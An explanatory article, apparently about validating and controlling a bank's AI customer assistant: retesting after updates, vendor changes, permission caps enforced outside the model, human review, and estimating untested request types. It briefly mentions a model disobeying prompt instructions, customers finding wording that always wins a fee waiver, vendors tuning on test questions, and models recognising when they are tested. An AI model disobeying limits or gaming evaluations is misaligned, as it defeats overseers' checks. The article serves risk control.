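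One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems, although it could write simple programs. The tester should rephrase the request, add worked examples and allow several attempts. If the tester finds an unplanned ability, the bank can block it, or extend the permitted use and test the ability properly. The bank could also decide that the ability is harmless, but someone should make and sign that decision.

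### Repeating tests after a change

A validation result applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. If the bank adds a sentence to the prompt asking the assistant to be brief, the assistant may start leaving out the conditions attached to a fee. Giving it a new tool can matter even more. The ability to write convincing letters is fairly harmless if the assistant can only chat, but not if it can send email from the bank's address. Steptoe makes the general point that changing an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the underlying model stays the same.

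The bank may not know when the model changes. According to a second National Law Review article, existing vendors may modify the underlying model or add AI functions without updating the contract. Greenberg Traurig notes that the vendor may also have built its product on another company's model, in which case the bank depends on a developer with which it has no contract. The bank should ask for advance notice of changes from every company in this chain and, where possible, for the right to stay on the old version until it has repeated its tests. A developer's forecast of the new version's scores doesn't replace those tests, because forecasts cover only tasks that someone has specified.

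Suppose that after an update the assistant gets 22 of the same 2,000 questions wrong, compared with 16 before. A difference that small could easily be chance. Comparing the answers one by one is more useful. The new version might have corrected 12 of the old errors and made 18 new ones. If 11 of those 18 give the interest rate of a savings account that the bank no longer offers, the bank has found a specific fault, which matters much more than the totals. The validator should also add new questions each time, in case the vendor has tuned the model on the old ones.

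### Limiting what the model can do

Limiting the assistant's permissions reduces the harm from abilities that the bank's tests miss. Suppose the bank lets the assistant waive its $29 overdraft fees and handles about 1,300 conversations a day. If a customer discovers and publishes wording that always gets a waiver, the bank could lose nearly $38,000 in a day. If its software allows no more than 100 waivers a day, the daily loss can't exceed $2,900, and staff can find the problem the next morning. The limit caps the loss whether the cause is a clever customer, a faulty update or an ability that nobody foresaw, so the bank doesn't need to predict which of these will happen.

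Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limit. An instruction in the prompt to grant no more than 100 waivers works only if the model obeys it, and disobedience is one of the failures the bank wants to guard against. Greenberg Traurig lists several such controls from the OCC's framework, including permissions no broader than the task needs, limits on how often an agent can act, and a switch to stop it.

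Human approval is a more expensive control. Reading 40,000 replies a month for two minutes each would take over 1,300 hours, or about eight full-time jobs. If a bank hired one person to do it, that person would have to approve most replies with very little checking. One person could reasonably review 100 waivers a day, though.

Permissions do less to control what an assistant tells people. An assistant can misstate an interest rate without access to any system, and the OCC's framework mentions made-up fees and rates as a source of legal risk. Legal 500 reports that the OCC suggests limiting automated statements and verifying them where more is at stake. In the invented bank, the software could insert fees and rates directly from the schedule and have the model write only the explanation around them. That should remove most wrong figures, but the explanation could still apply the right fee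 to the wrong account.

### Recording what nobody tested

A validation report normally lists the tests and their results. For a language model, it should also list what the validator did not test. In the invented review, this might include conversations of more than 30 messages, languages other than English and Spanish, uploaded photographs, and customers acting for someone who has died. For each item, the validator could explain why they left it out and how the bank handles it in the meantime, such as by passing every bereavement case to staff.

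Such a list gives the next validator a place to start and stops a manager from assuming that approval for one use covers another. It may soon also help banks decide which vendor risks to accept, since a bank cannot deliberately accept a risk it doesn't know about. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports on a proposal under which banks could accept some remaining risk from a vendor if reducing it is impractical or there are few alternatives. The comment period ended on 16 November 2026, and the final version, like SR 26-2, would not be enforceable.

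### Abilities nobody thought to test

The list of omissions has the same weakness as the tests, because the validator can include only what they thought of. The error rate of 0.8 per cent applies to questions like those in the sample. People ask a chatbot for things they would never ask a bank clerk, and the rate does not measure how the assistant handles requests that no customer made before it existed.

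A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates how much of this is still to come. Staff sort the pilot conversations by kind of request and count the kinds that appeared exactly once. They divide that count by the number of conversations to estimate the chance that the next conversation will be of a kind not yet seen. If 120 kinds appeared once among the 10,000 pilot conversations, the estimate is 1.2 per cent, or about 12 of the next 1,000 conversations. The bank could use this estimate to decide whether to extend the pilot before opening the assistant to everyone.

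The estimate depends on how finely staff sort the requests. It also assumes that customers will keep behaving as they did in the pilot, which they may not do once someone posts a trick online. It covers only how often new requests will arrive, not how much harm the assistant's answers will do. A bank can find more tests to run by paying outsiders to look for unexpected uses, as the inverse scaling contest paid people to look for failures, but a clean result still covers only the abilities they tried to find. Testing may also become less reliable if models get better at recognising when someone is testing them, as OpenAI's Pachocki expects.
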